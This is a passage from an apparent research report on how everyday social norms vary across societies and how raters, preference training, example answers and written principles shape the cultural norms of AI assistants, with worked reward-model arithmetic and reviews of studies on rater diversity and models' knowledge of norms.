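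Participants also agreed about what was wrong with each behavior. The researchers asked some of them to choose a critic's main objection to it, such as that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. People generally thought kissing in a job interview was vulgar, laughing out loud in a library was inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies made no sense. The researchers split the societies in half by their moral values and compared the answers. Across the 150 combinations, the correlation between the halves was 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense, where 1 would be a perfect match.

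Societies differed more in how much weight they gave to these problems. Eriksson and colleagues measured this with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies scored higher on what the researchers call individualistic morality if people cared more about protecting individuals than about loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from -1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Higher-scoring societies were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behavior, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior. The score accounted for 57 percent of the variation between societies in overall permissiveness.

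The average rating was 0.28 points higher for each additional point of individualistic morality. By this estimate, Swedes would rate a typical behavior about 0.9 points more acceptable than Ethiopians would. That difference is too small to make shouting at a funeral acceptable anywhere, but it is enough to make a behavior in the middle of the scale slightly appropriate in Sweden and slightly inappropriate in Ethiopia.

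The survey probably overstates agreement somewhat. More than half of the participants were students, and their average age was 27, so they may resemble one another more than their compatriots do. Researchers had to leave out the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about kissing and flirting in Kuwait, behaviors on which the two countries might have differed most from the rest. The dilemmas also may not measure quite the same thing in every society, as Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge, so small differences in scores mean little.

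Mälardalen University's announcement overstates the results by describing them as evidence of "a common moral compass". The survey did not include boasting, lying or cheating, and the researchers did not examine settings where rank or loyalty matters. Arguing at work, for example, could mean correcting an intern or contradicting the chief executive. Researchers have since tested language models against these results, which therefore cover only part of what an assistant has to judge.

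Eriksson and colleagues also compared 12 of the behaviors with ratings that Gelfand and colleagues had collected in 2000–2003. In the 22 societies in the main comparison, people in 2023–2024 mostly still considered the same behaviors inappropriate. The changes were small, but many went in the same direction in almost every society. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, by an average of 0.56 points. Arguing became less acceptable in 86 percent of them, with an average fall of 0.31 points.

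Eriksson and colleagues had expected people to become more tolerant of vulgar behavior as concern with purity declined, but people became stricter about it. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as inconsiderate because it can be a way of offending others, but the survey doesn't test this explanation.

The average rating for bargaining rose in about 40 percent of the societies, but changes elsewhere canceled this out, so the global average did not change. An assistant that relied on the global trend would miss changes in both directions.

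### Punishing generous players

Surveys measure what people approve of, but not what they will pay to stop. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) tested this with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, who played a public goods game. In this game, everyone gains if all contribute to a shared project, but each person gains more by leaving it to others to contribute.

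Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens, worth real money, and chose how many to put into the project. For every token in the project, each of the four players received 0.4 tokens, whether or not they had contributed. A player earned 20 tokens, minus her own contribution, plus 0.4 times the group's total. If everyone contributed 20 tokens, each earned 32. If one player kept everything while the other three contributed 20 each, she earned 44 and they earned 24 each. Economists call a player who does this a free rider.

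In one version, the round ended there. In the other, players saw what the others had contributed and could spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target. Nobody learned who had punished them. The same four people played each version for ten rounds.

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders to a fairly similar extent. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. The table ranks nine of the cities by their rate of antisocial punishment, highest first.

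| City | Rank for antisocial punishment (of 16) | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Istanbul | 6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Seoul | 7 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Copenhagen | 9 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Chengdu | 12 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Melbourne | 15 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 16 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

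When players couldn't punish each other, the students in Melbourne were the least generous, and those in Muscat were slightly more generous than those in Boston. Once they could, contributions nearly tripled in Melbourne and doubled in Boston but stayed the same in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, contributions were lower where there was more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of -0.90. Punishment worked well in Seoul and Chengdu but not in Athens, so the pattern isn't a split between East and West.

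Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were less critical of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. People in all these countries still disapproved, on balance, of such cheating. The lowest country average among the 16 groups was 6.9, on a scale where 10 means that it is never justified.

Calling the punishment antisocial assumes that the punisher is at fault. There is a good case for this, because the punisher pays to hurt someone whose contributions benefit her, and the group ends up poorer. But suppose that three players think 5 tokens are enough and the fourth contributes 15. The three may feel that the fourth has made them look bad, as employees might resent a colleague who works every weekend. If they share an expectation that nobody should give so much, the fourth player has broken their norm. "Antisocial" could then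 describe the punisher, for damaging cooperation, or, more loosely, the high contributor, for breaking the group's rules.

Herrmann and colleagues did not ask the students how much people ought to contribute, so the experiment can't show that any group had such a norm. The researchers think revenge was the likely motive in most places, since students punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They also mention resentment of do-gooders, a wish to make everyone behave alike, and distrust of strangers, who may count as outsiders in more collectivist societies.

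Bryson, Mitchell and Powers argue in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that the label "antisocial punishment" is misleading. Revenge cannot explain all such punishment, because some of it occurred in the first round, before anyone had a grievance. Sometimes the lowest contributor punished the second-lowest, apparently to make that person contribute more. If this worked, the rest of the group also benefited, at the punisher's expense. Bryson and colleagues keep the term because it is clearly defined, but warn against using it to pass moral judgment.

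The definition also makes hostility to generosity look more common than it was. A player who gave 3 tokens and punished someone who gave 5 counts as an antisocial punisher, although neither was generous. In *Who punishes?*, Andrews (2024) reanalyzed the data by how much each target had contributed, regardless of what the punisher had given. Players who contributed more received less punishment in every city except Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no reliable relationship. Even in those two cities, the students did not single out generous players for punishment.

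Researchers can also classify the same act differently. Curry and colleagues count revenge as cooperation because it is a form of reciprocity, and they count following local conventions as cooperation because it helps one's group. A player who retaliates against a generous contributor who punished him could therefore be cooperative under their scheme but antisocial in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment.

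### Moral rules and conventions

One way to separate shared judgments from local ones is to ask whether an act would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed this test in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers ask a child whether it would be all right to hit someone if the teacher allowed it, or in a country with no rule against it. They then ask the same questions about speaking in class without raising a hand. Even young children typically answer that hitting would still be wrong but speaking without raising a hand would be fine.

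Turiel concluded that people distinguish moral rules, which protect people from harm and injustice, from conventions, which keep social life orderly. People think moral rules apply everywhere but accept that a group can change its conventions. If everyone classified the same rules as moral, an assistant could apply one set of moral rules worldwide and adapt to local conventions.

In a 1993 study, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that were offensive but seemed to harm nobody. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and uses it to clean her bathroom. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities mostly treated such acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them morally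 wrong. The judgments of well-off people in the three cities resembled one another more than they resembled those of poorer people in the same city, so a person's country would have been a poor predictor of their judgments.

Defenders of Turiel's view can reply that these participants did see harm in the stories, perhaps to the family's feelings or to the nation. Eriksson and colleagues make a similar suggestion about vulgarity. If so, morality would still be linked to harm, but people would disagree about what counts as harm, so an assistant could not identify the universal rules by checking which acts hurt someone.

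In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues tested the other half of the distinction by asking whether people always think harmful acts are wrong regardless of time and authority. In one of their stories, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Participants were much more willing to accept the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when it was common and legal, than if it happened today. They treated a rule against serious harm partly as a convention. But a participant who said the whipping was "OK" may have meant only that the officer was less to blame because he knew no better.

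It is also uncertain how widely people distinguish moral rules from other rules. Curry and colleagues quote the philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, who argued in 2010 that researchers had not shown that many cultures have norms with all the features usually considered moral. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study by Curry and colleagues, expects that punching a stranger would cause trouble in any community. Both claims could be true, since people can object to a punch without thinking that the rule against it holds regardless of what any authority says.

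Conventions can also determine whether an act does harm. A poker player who bluffs doesn't wrong the others, because they agreed to a game that includes bluffing. If all the buyers in a market expect sellers to double their opening prices, a seller who does so misleads none of them, but may cheat a tourist who takes the price at face value. An assistant that advises the seller has to know the convention to tell whether a moral rule against deception applies.

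### Words that describe and condemn

Some of the agreement between societies comes from the words people use. Words such as "boastful", "cruel" and "courageous" describe conduct and evaluate it at the same time. Philosophers call these thick concepts, a term that Bernard Williams made popular in 1985. Someone who calls a woman boastful is saying that she talked about her merits more than she should have. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate without describing much.

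Almost everyone will agree that people should not be boastful, because the word "boastful" implies criticism. To find out whether two societies judge the same conduct alike, researchers have to describe it more neutrally, for example as telling one's manager, "I led the migration." They also have to avoid the word "lie", because the Chinese and Canadian adults in the studies of modesty applied it to different statements.

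This weakens some evidence of shared values more than others. Curry and colleagues' readers counted loaded phrases as signs of approval, so some of the agreement they found may come from the anthropologists' vocabulary. For example, "family loyalty" is already a favorable description, but it could refer to a man giving his brother a job, which a rival applicant might call nepotism. Eriksson and colleagues mostly used plainer descriptions, such as laughing or eating, so their results are harder to explain this way. However, "vulgar" and "inconsiderate" are thick concepts, and translators may not have found exact equivalents in every language.

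Philosophers disagree about whether one can separate the description from the criticism. R. M. Hare thought a person could learn which conduct a society calls boastful and use the word accurately without sharing the disapproval. John McDowell doubted this, arguing that the things a thick concept covers may have nothing in common that a person could see without understanding why people care about them. An outsider could then memorize many examples of boasting and still misjudge the next one.

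If Hare is right, lists of local examples might teach a model to recognize boasting in any society. McDowell's view implies that the model would also need some grasp of the concerns behind the word, such as fear of embarrassing a colleague or of seeming to rank oneself above a superior. Researchers can partly test which view is right by checking whether a model that has learned from examples applies the word to new cases as local people do.

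Thick concepts also make it easy to criticize someone without stating a standard. If an assistant tells a user that her email sounds pushy, she cannot tell whether it has noticed something in the text or applied a norm that the recipient may not share. If it tells her instead that the email asks for a reply three times and sets a deadline of tomorrow, she can check this and judge how the recipient would take it.

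### What disagreement proves

Some people conclude from moral disagreement that no society's standards are correct for everyone. Their argument starts from descriptive moral relativism, the factual claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than any agreement (Gowans, 2020, *Moral Relativism*). Relativists in the fuller sense add that a moral judgment can be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Prominent defenders of this view include Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and Wong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

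The evidence from everyday norms and from anthropologists' records counts against the factual claim, at least in its strongest form. Even if the claim were true, disagreement alone would not establish relativism or any of the other conclusions philosophers have drawn from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many ancient Greek philosophers acknowledged moral diversity, but those who gave up on objective morality more often concluded that nobody has moral knowledge than that morality is relative. Others have used disagreement to argue that there are no moral truths, or that moral statements express attitudes. The encyclopedia's *Moral Disagreement* adds that some philosophers have even used it to support moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on what people think.

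Some apparent moral disagreements also reflect only a difference in circumstances. Two negotiators may judge a secretive tactic differently only because one of them can rely on the courts. If they would agree about what to do in each situation, they have no moral disagreement. The argument for relativism therefore needs a stronger premise than that people's judgments differ. *Moral Relativism and the Argument from Disagreement* (Ryan, 2003) states the premise as the claim that reasoning cannot settle some disagreements between societies. Surveys and economic games do not test this, because nobody gives the participants the relevant facts, lets them argue and checks whether they still disagree.

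Even if some disagreements survived such a discussion, one side could still be mistaken, just as a person can hold a false belief about history that no argument will change. Relativists may answer that historians can point to documents, while nothing comparable decides a moral dispute. That point is serious, but it concerns evidence in ethics, and the survey results add little to it. Philosophers also disagree persistently about relativism itself, so if persistent disagreement made truth relative, relativism would be true only relative to some people's standards.

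Agreement doesn't make a judgment right either. For much of history, people in many societies accepted slavery, and it was still wrong. Curry and colleagues write that their results give no support to the more extreme versions of moral relativism. This is fair if they mean the claim that societies' values have little in common. But a relativist can accept that people in many societies approve of bravery and still hold that bravery is good only by those societies' standards.

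Developers can adapt an assistant's advice to local norms without resolving this dispute. Someone who believes in a universal duty to show respect can still think that people show it with first names in one office and titles in another. Knowing whether people agree on a judgment isn't enough to decide whether an assistant should defer to a local norm.

People who share a value may apply it differently, especially when they have something at stake. In an experiment that Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in their comment on Curry and colleagues' study, one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Both cared about fairness, but each favored the division that paid them more. An assistant that advised them to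 "be fair" would not settle their dispute.

People can agree completely about which conduct is worse and still disagree about the cases users most often ask about. Suppose people in two countries rank ten emails asking for an overdue payment in the same order, from the meekest to the most aggressive. Those in the first country consider the last four pushy, while those in the second consider only the last two pushy. They disagree only about the seventh and eighth emails, but a user is more likely to need advice on those than on the first or the tenth.

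## How raters' judgments become a model's habits

Whether an assistant calls an email about an overdue payment pushy depends partly on the people who rated answers during its training. If a moderate majority of raters prefer one kind of answer, training on their votes can make the assistant give that kind nearly every time. But raters are only one source of an assistant's norms, and comparisons of models at different stages of training suggest that the example answers they learn from may matter more.

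### Who the raters are

Lodoen and Orchard described half of OpenAI's raters as Filipino or Bangladeshi and Anthropic's as largely white, drawing on papers the two companies published in 2022. The companies have replaced their models many times since and may have replaced the raters too, so the figures are no guide to who shaped the assistants of 2026.

Few published collections of safety ratings record both where the raters came from and details such as age and gender. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for such collections and found only eight among 1,062 candidate records. They add that the datasets developers use for alignment typically draw on raters from few places, though the papers they cite for this date from 2022. A company's private data could be more or less varied than the public data.

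Fuller disclosures also leave out some details. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, broke down a group of 252 raters working for Google by age, gender, race and education. They reported that the raters were contractors whose pay met living-wage laws, but withheld the hourly rate, citing privacy.

Records of individual votes contain even less detail. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, outsiders can typically see the prompt, the answers, which answer won and often the time of the vote. They can't always tell which votes came from the same rater, and they usually know nothing about the rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. An analyst who found a preference for boastful self-appraisals in such data could not tell whether it came from raters in Manila, raters in Ohio or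 one tired person at the end of a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that sustained stress changes what raters reward, and that the effect would not average out if many raters worked under the same conditions. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

### What the instructions ask

Raters' own norms matter only as far as the instructions allow. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crowd raters from trained raters. Crowd raters give their own view on a scale from not harmful to completely harmful, while trained raters follow detailed guidelines and answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

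Suppose a guideline defines a payment reminder as pushy if it sets a deadline of less than a week. Trained raters in Manila and Ohio would mostly agree, and they would be applying the norm of whoever wrote the guideline. If raters are told only to choose the more professional reminder, they have to use their own norms or guess at the client's.

Mishra and colleagues point out that raters also use scales differently, with some using only the ends and others clustering around certain scores. If one country's raters give a message an average harm score of 3 and another's give it a 2, they may disagree about the message or just use the numbers differently. Asking raters to choose the better of two answers avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how strongly they prefer the one they choose.

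Developers also remove raters they consider unreliable. Homan and colleagues flagged people who disagreed with the others unusually often, gave the same response repeatedly, or worked suspiciously fast or slowly. They then inspected the response patterns by hand and removed 31 raters. Screening on agreement alone might exclude careful raters with uncommon norms, and the manual inspection gives them some protection.

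### Which answers the raters compare

Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. Developers usually produce these by running one or more models several times on the same prompt. Suppose all four drafts of a self-appraisal begin with "I led". A rater who would prefer "We completed" has to choose on some other basis, such as length. Her choice will then look like a preference for short drafts, and no later analysis of the data can recover her preference for "We completed".

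*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), measured how often this happens. It used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

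The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each, they prepared a balanced answer and two answers that leaned in opposite directions, and added an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The polling company YouGov then recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in their own language and chose a favorite answer to each.

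People's choices varied widely within every country. When the researchers put the same prompts in English to 21 language models, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of participants had scores within the range the models covered. The answers leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

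The 41 percent figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. About 70 percent of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's score on a dimension was based on only about seven choices. With so few choices, chance alone would spread people's scores out, even if their tastes were identical. Chance affected the models' scores less, because each one averaged answers to all the relevant prompts. The main analysis also left out cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer.

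The finding about candidate answers doesn't depend on that comparison. When a model answered the same prompt four times independently, the four answers included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time and a survival one 30 percent of the time. Allowing more randomness in word choice did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

Zhang and colleagues respond with what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer to 53 percent. Standard training methods then learned people's preferences for these values much better. Answers from a single model prompted this way were better training data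 than ordinary answers from all 21 models.

The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so other researchers can see where raters disagreed. Raters explained their choice in 44 percent of cases, which could help show whether someone rejected a self-appraisal because it was boastful or because it was long.

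The dataset has two gaps in its coverage of these norms. First, it includes no raters living in East Asia, where most of the evidence on modesty comes from. Second, a model generating answers to represent "diverse values" might write one religious answer and three secular ones, all of them boastful, so a developer studying modesty would probably have to ask the model for modest answers.

### How pooling turns a majority into a habit

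Once the raters have voted, the reward model gives each answer a score. Developers commonly relate scores to votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer, and d is the first answer's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, d is 0 and P is 50 percent. Solving for d gives the score gap that matches a known preference: d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

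Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the formula to show that when raters judge in different states of mind, the reward model learns the average of their preferences. The same arithmetic applies to raters from different cultures. Suppose a company's raters compare two versions of a self-appraisal, one self-promoting and one modest. Group A makes up 85 percent of the raters and prefers the self-promoting version 70 percent of the time, while Group B makes up the other 15 percent and prefers it 30 percent of the time. The pooled preference is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64, so the reward gap is ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58.

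The reward model no longer distinguishes the two groups. It would have learned the same gap if every rater had chosen the self-promoting version 64 percent of the time.

Training then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the version that entered this stage. The penalty keeps the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. In the simplest case, with two possible drafts and training that runs until nothing more can be gained, the result is:

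new odds = old odds × e^(d / β)

The odds are the chance of writing the self-promoting draft divided by the chance of writing the modest one, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the assistant starts at 50/50 and β is 0.2, the new odds are e^(0.58 / 0.2), or about 18 to 1. The assistant then writes the self-promoting draft about 95 percent of the time, although more than a third of the raters' votes were for the modest one.

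The table compares this with two other ways of using the same raters. The last two columns give the chance that a user from each group gets the draft they prefer, assuming users' tastes match the raters'.

| How the company uses the votes | Pooled preference | Reward gap | Self-promoting drafts | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pools 85% A and 15% B | 64% | 0.58 | 95% | 68% | 32% |
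| Pools 50% A and 50% B | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trains separately for A | 70% | 0.85 | 99% | 69% | – |
| Trains separately for B | 30% | −0.85 | 1% | – | 69% |

Recruiting equal numbers of raters from each group removes group A's advantage, but the gap falls to zero and the assistant chooses each draft half the time, which suits neither group. Community Alignment faces the same problem, because its varied candidate answers reveal a disagreement that pooling the ratings hides again. To serve both groups, the assistant needs some sign of which norm applies, such as the country of the employee's manager.

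Training separately for each group also has a drawback, because the three in ten members of group A who prefer the modest draft would almost never get it unless they asked.

When the gap is zero, the assistant also keeps its previous habit. If career guides and example answers had already taught it to write the self-promoting draft 90 percent of the time, perfectly balanced raters would leave it at 90 percent.

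The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty. With a β of 1, the assistant would write the self-promoting draft 64 percent of the time, matching the raters. With a β of 0.1, it would do so more than 99 percent of the time. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how any particular product behaves, because real assistants choose among countless wordings and developers stop training before it reaches the ideal result.

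### How much a rater's background matters

The example assumes that the two groups differ a great deal. Most research on whether they do uses safety ratings, in which people judge whether a text is harmful or offensive. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports a Google study in which raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations with a chatbot. About 40 people answered 24 safety questions on each conversation, whereas developers often use three to five raters.

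On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small panel can easily miss such a split. If half of all raters consider an answer unsafe, three raters chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time.

Indian raters differed from one another about twice as much as Americans did, so a small sample would represent opinion less reliably in India than in the United States. Women's ratings also resembled one another closely and differed from men's.

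Some of the disagreement came from raters' inconsistency rather than their backgrounds. Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

Homan and colleagues analyzed these ratings together with ratings of another 350 conversations. When they held other characteristics constant, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but combinations of the two did. They estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to do so. Age also had a clear effect, but the article is inconsistent about its direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, and more according to a chart caption. The analysis did not include country,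 so it can't show whether Indian and American raters would still differ after these adjustments.

Weak average effects can hide sharp disagreement about particular messages. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Among American raters, 70 percent of Black people and 36 percent of white people considered the reply unsafe. That gap would barely affect an average over a thousand conversations, most of which have nothing to do with lynching.

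The 2026 study by Saakyan and colleagues covers far more countries. They grouped raters in the eight datasets into cultural zones, such as Latin America or Confucian Asia, based on Inglehart and Welzel's map of values. In six of the eight, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions even after they accounted for characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity.

Adding the zones reduced the unexplained differences between raters by an average of only 4.64 percent. The average falls to about 2.7 percent without one dataset, in which raters from each culture judged their own set of images. Knowing a rater's part of the world therefore helps little in predicting how strict that rater is.

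This measure captures only how strict raters are overall, and two equally strict groups could object to different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also divided countries into four quadrants of the values map and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. About 10 percent of items met this test in most of the datasets. One was an insulting comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. For 289 of the 485 such items in the largest dataset, the objecting quadrant was the one high on traditional and survival values.

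The 10 percent figure is rough. Some quadrants had only three raters for an item, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. Under a stricter test, the share fell to about 3 percent.

Even a slight difference between raters can matter after training. With the same starting point and penalty as in the example, a model trained on a pooled preference of 55 percent writes the preferred draft 73 percent of the time. A study of raters alone can therefore underestimate how much their background affects the assistant. Raters may disagree more about boasting or pushiness than about hate speech, but we can't tell from these datasets because their ratings all concern harm and offense.

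### Ratings by native speakers

*CARE*, by Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), comes closer to everyday norms. The researchers collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese cultures, and 31,700 answers by people and models. One category of questions covered how people should treat one another. To find norms that textbooks leave out, the researchers had international students look through social media posts about culture shock and write their own questions. Native speakers then scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations.

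These instructions avoid part of the pooling problem. Each question concerns a known culture, and the raters judge what suits that culture, so the data link each norm to a context. If raters were told only to choose the better answer, the data would mix the norms of the three cultures.

The researchers trained four small models to favor the best-rated answer to each question over the worst-rated one. They tested each model on 30 questions about norms in each culture. The scores rose for all four models in all three cultures, by an average of about 0.4 points out of 10. The largest gain was 0.83 points, on Arab norms, and the smallest was 0.03, on Japanese norms. With so few questions, the smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain why all 12 scores rose.

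Training on CARE also worked better than training on general preference data, even though some of the general datasets were many times larger. This is good evidence that changing the raters, questions and instructions together can change which norms a model follows, but it does not show which of the three mattered most.

The results of Guo and colleagues only partly support their claim that models that knew little about a culture beforehand hardly improved. On Chinese culture as a whole, Mistral rose only from 3.53 to 3.61, but Llama started almost as low, at 3.78, and rose to 4.88, the largest gain among the four models.

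The main weakness is the small number of raters. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers supplied most of the scores. When nine others rescored samples of the answers, they agreed closely, but people who know a culture well may agree about what is customary and still disagree about whether it is right. Two raters also can't represent the differences between Morocco and Iraq, or between a Chinese factory and a Chinese university.

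### Other sources of the same norms

Comparing versions of a model from different stages of training is one way to separate the influence of raters from other possible causes. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) did this in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, using questions about culture that didn't specify a place, such as what values shape family life. The model had to choose a place and answer briefly.

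They first asked eight widely used models 1,320 questions in 24 languages. The models mostly chose countries where the language of the question was official. Outside those countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States, and one named both equally often. In English, the eight models together named Japan more often than the United States, by 2,893 mentions to 2,028, even though the United States counts as a home country for that language.

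The researchers then tested OLMo, a family of open models whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training. The base version learned only from the large text collection. The next also learned from example answers, and the final version went through the remaining training, including on preferences. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many times each version named Japan or the United States per 100 English questions it answered.

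| Model | Country | Base version | After example answers | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Japan | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| | United States | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Japan | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| | United States | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Japan | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| | United States | 26 | 17 | 13 |

In all three models, the largest change came with the example answers. Later training changed the results much less, though it cut the largest model's mentions of Japan from 28 to 17. The example answers did not always favor the United States, whose share fell in Olmo-3-7B while Japan's rose sixfold.

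This is evidence against raters being the main cause of the preference for Japan and the United States, at least in these models. But the comparison has weaknesses. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them a prompt with worked examples, but the Olmo-3 base model still failed to answer almost half the time. The researchers also compared the stages only in English.

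A model can name a country without applying its norms. It may choose Japan because Japanese festivals make a good example, and still write self-appraisals that a Japanese manager would find boastful. To learn where the model's norms came from, researchers would have to ask each version of it to write a self-appraisal.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, also found a change after the first stage of training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the base and finished versions of seven small models which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base versions hardly favored any country. After further training, six of the seven models had shifted in the direction one might expect from their developer's home country.

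Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, shifted the most, from neutral to favoring China by odds of about 18 to 1. The other shifts were smaller, and a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base versions may also have had leanings that the questions did not reveal.

The title of their article claims more than the evidence supports. The finished models had learned from example answers and other material as well as from preferences, and the experiment did not separate their effects. Developers also choose the examples and write the instructions, so "humans" could mean Alibaba's managers as easily as its raters.

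Neither study rules out the training text as a cause. A base model might have learned both American and Korean ways of writing a self-appraisal, and later training could then make one the default, but that default would still depend on what the text had taught. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Culture Funnel* that later training gives models too few chances to use their cultural knowledge. They had a language model label whether each of 5.6 million pieces of training data had cultural content, such as a festival, a local custom or a question about a particular country.

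Such content appeared in 65 percent of the sampled general text, 12 percent of the prompts in a set of example answers, and 0.8 percent of the prompts in a set that teaches step-by-step reasoning. Much of the decline comes from a shift toward mathematics and code, but the share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88 percent in the general text to 49 percent in the prompts for the example answers.

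Two features of the method may exaggerate the decline. The researchers sampled the same number of documents from every language except English, so their sample of general text is more varied than a typical model's training text. They also labeled the whole text of these documents but only the prompts in the later sets.

The labels also miss much of the content that matters for manners. An example answer that changes "we completed" to "I led" teaches a norm without mentioning any country, so it would probably be labeled as having no cultural content. A set of examples could therefore score near zero on this measure even if it taught American office manners throughout.

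AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers in place of a person, is another possible cause. It makes the nationality of the current raters irrelevant, but the model's judgments still reflect norms, which it may have learned from earlier raters. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 18 percent of the prompts in one widely used set of AI feedback. They describe this share as lower than in the example answers, but their figures show it is higher overall, partly because the feedback set contains much less mathematics.

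Developers could ask the judging model to imitate raters from different cultures. When Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four small models, none reliably predicted the judgments of all four quadrants. On the dataset that covered all four, the models predicted two quadrants' judgments no better than a program that always answered "unsafe". Larger models might do better. Small models were more useful for finding items on which the quadrants would disagree, which developers could then send to people.

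Written principles are the hardest cause to isolate, because a company can use the same sentence to write example answers, instruct raters and guide a judging model. None of these studies varied the principles. A developer could test their effect by training two copies of a model on principles that differ only in whether they mention local norms, and asking each copy to write the same employee's self-appraisal, once for a manager in Seoul and once for a manager in Chicago.

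## What models know about norms in different societies

An assistant can tailor self-appraisals to managers in Seoul and Chicago only if its model has learned how norms differ between the two places. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of knowledge by asking models to predict how people in a given country would rate simpler behavior. Models do this very well for the United States, but they are much worse at predicting how one society differs from another.

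### Predicting American norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely four models could estimate Americans' average ratings of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. The ratings came from 555 Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers compared the models' estimates and each participant's ratings with the averages. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer to the averages than at least 98 percent of participants.

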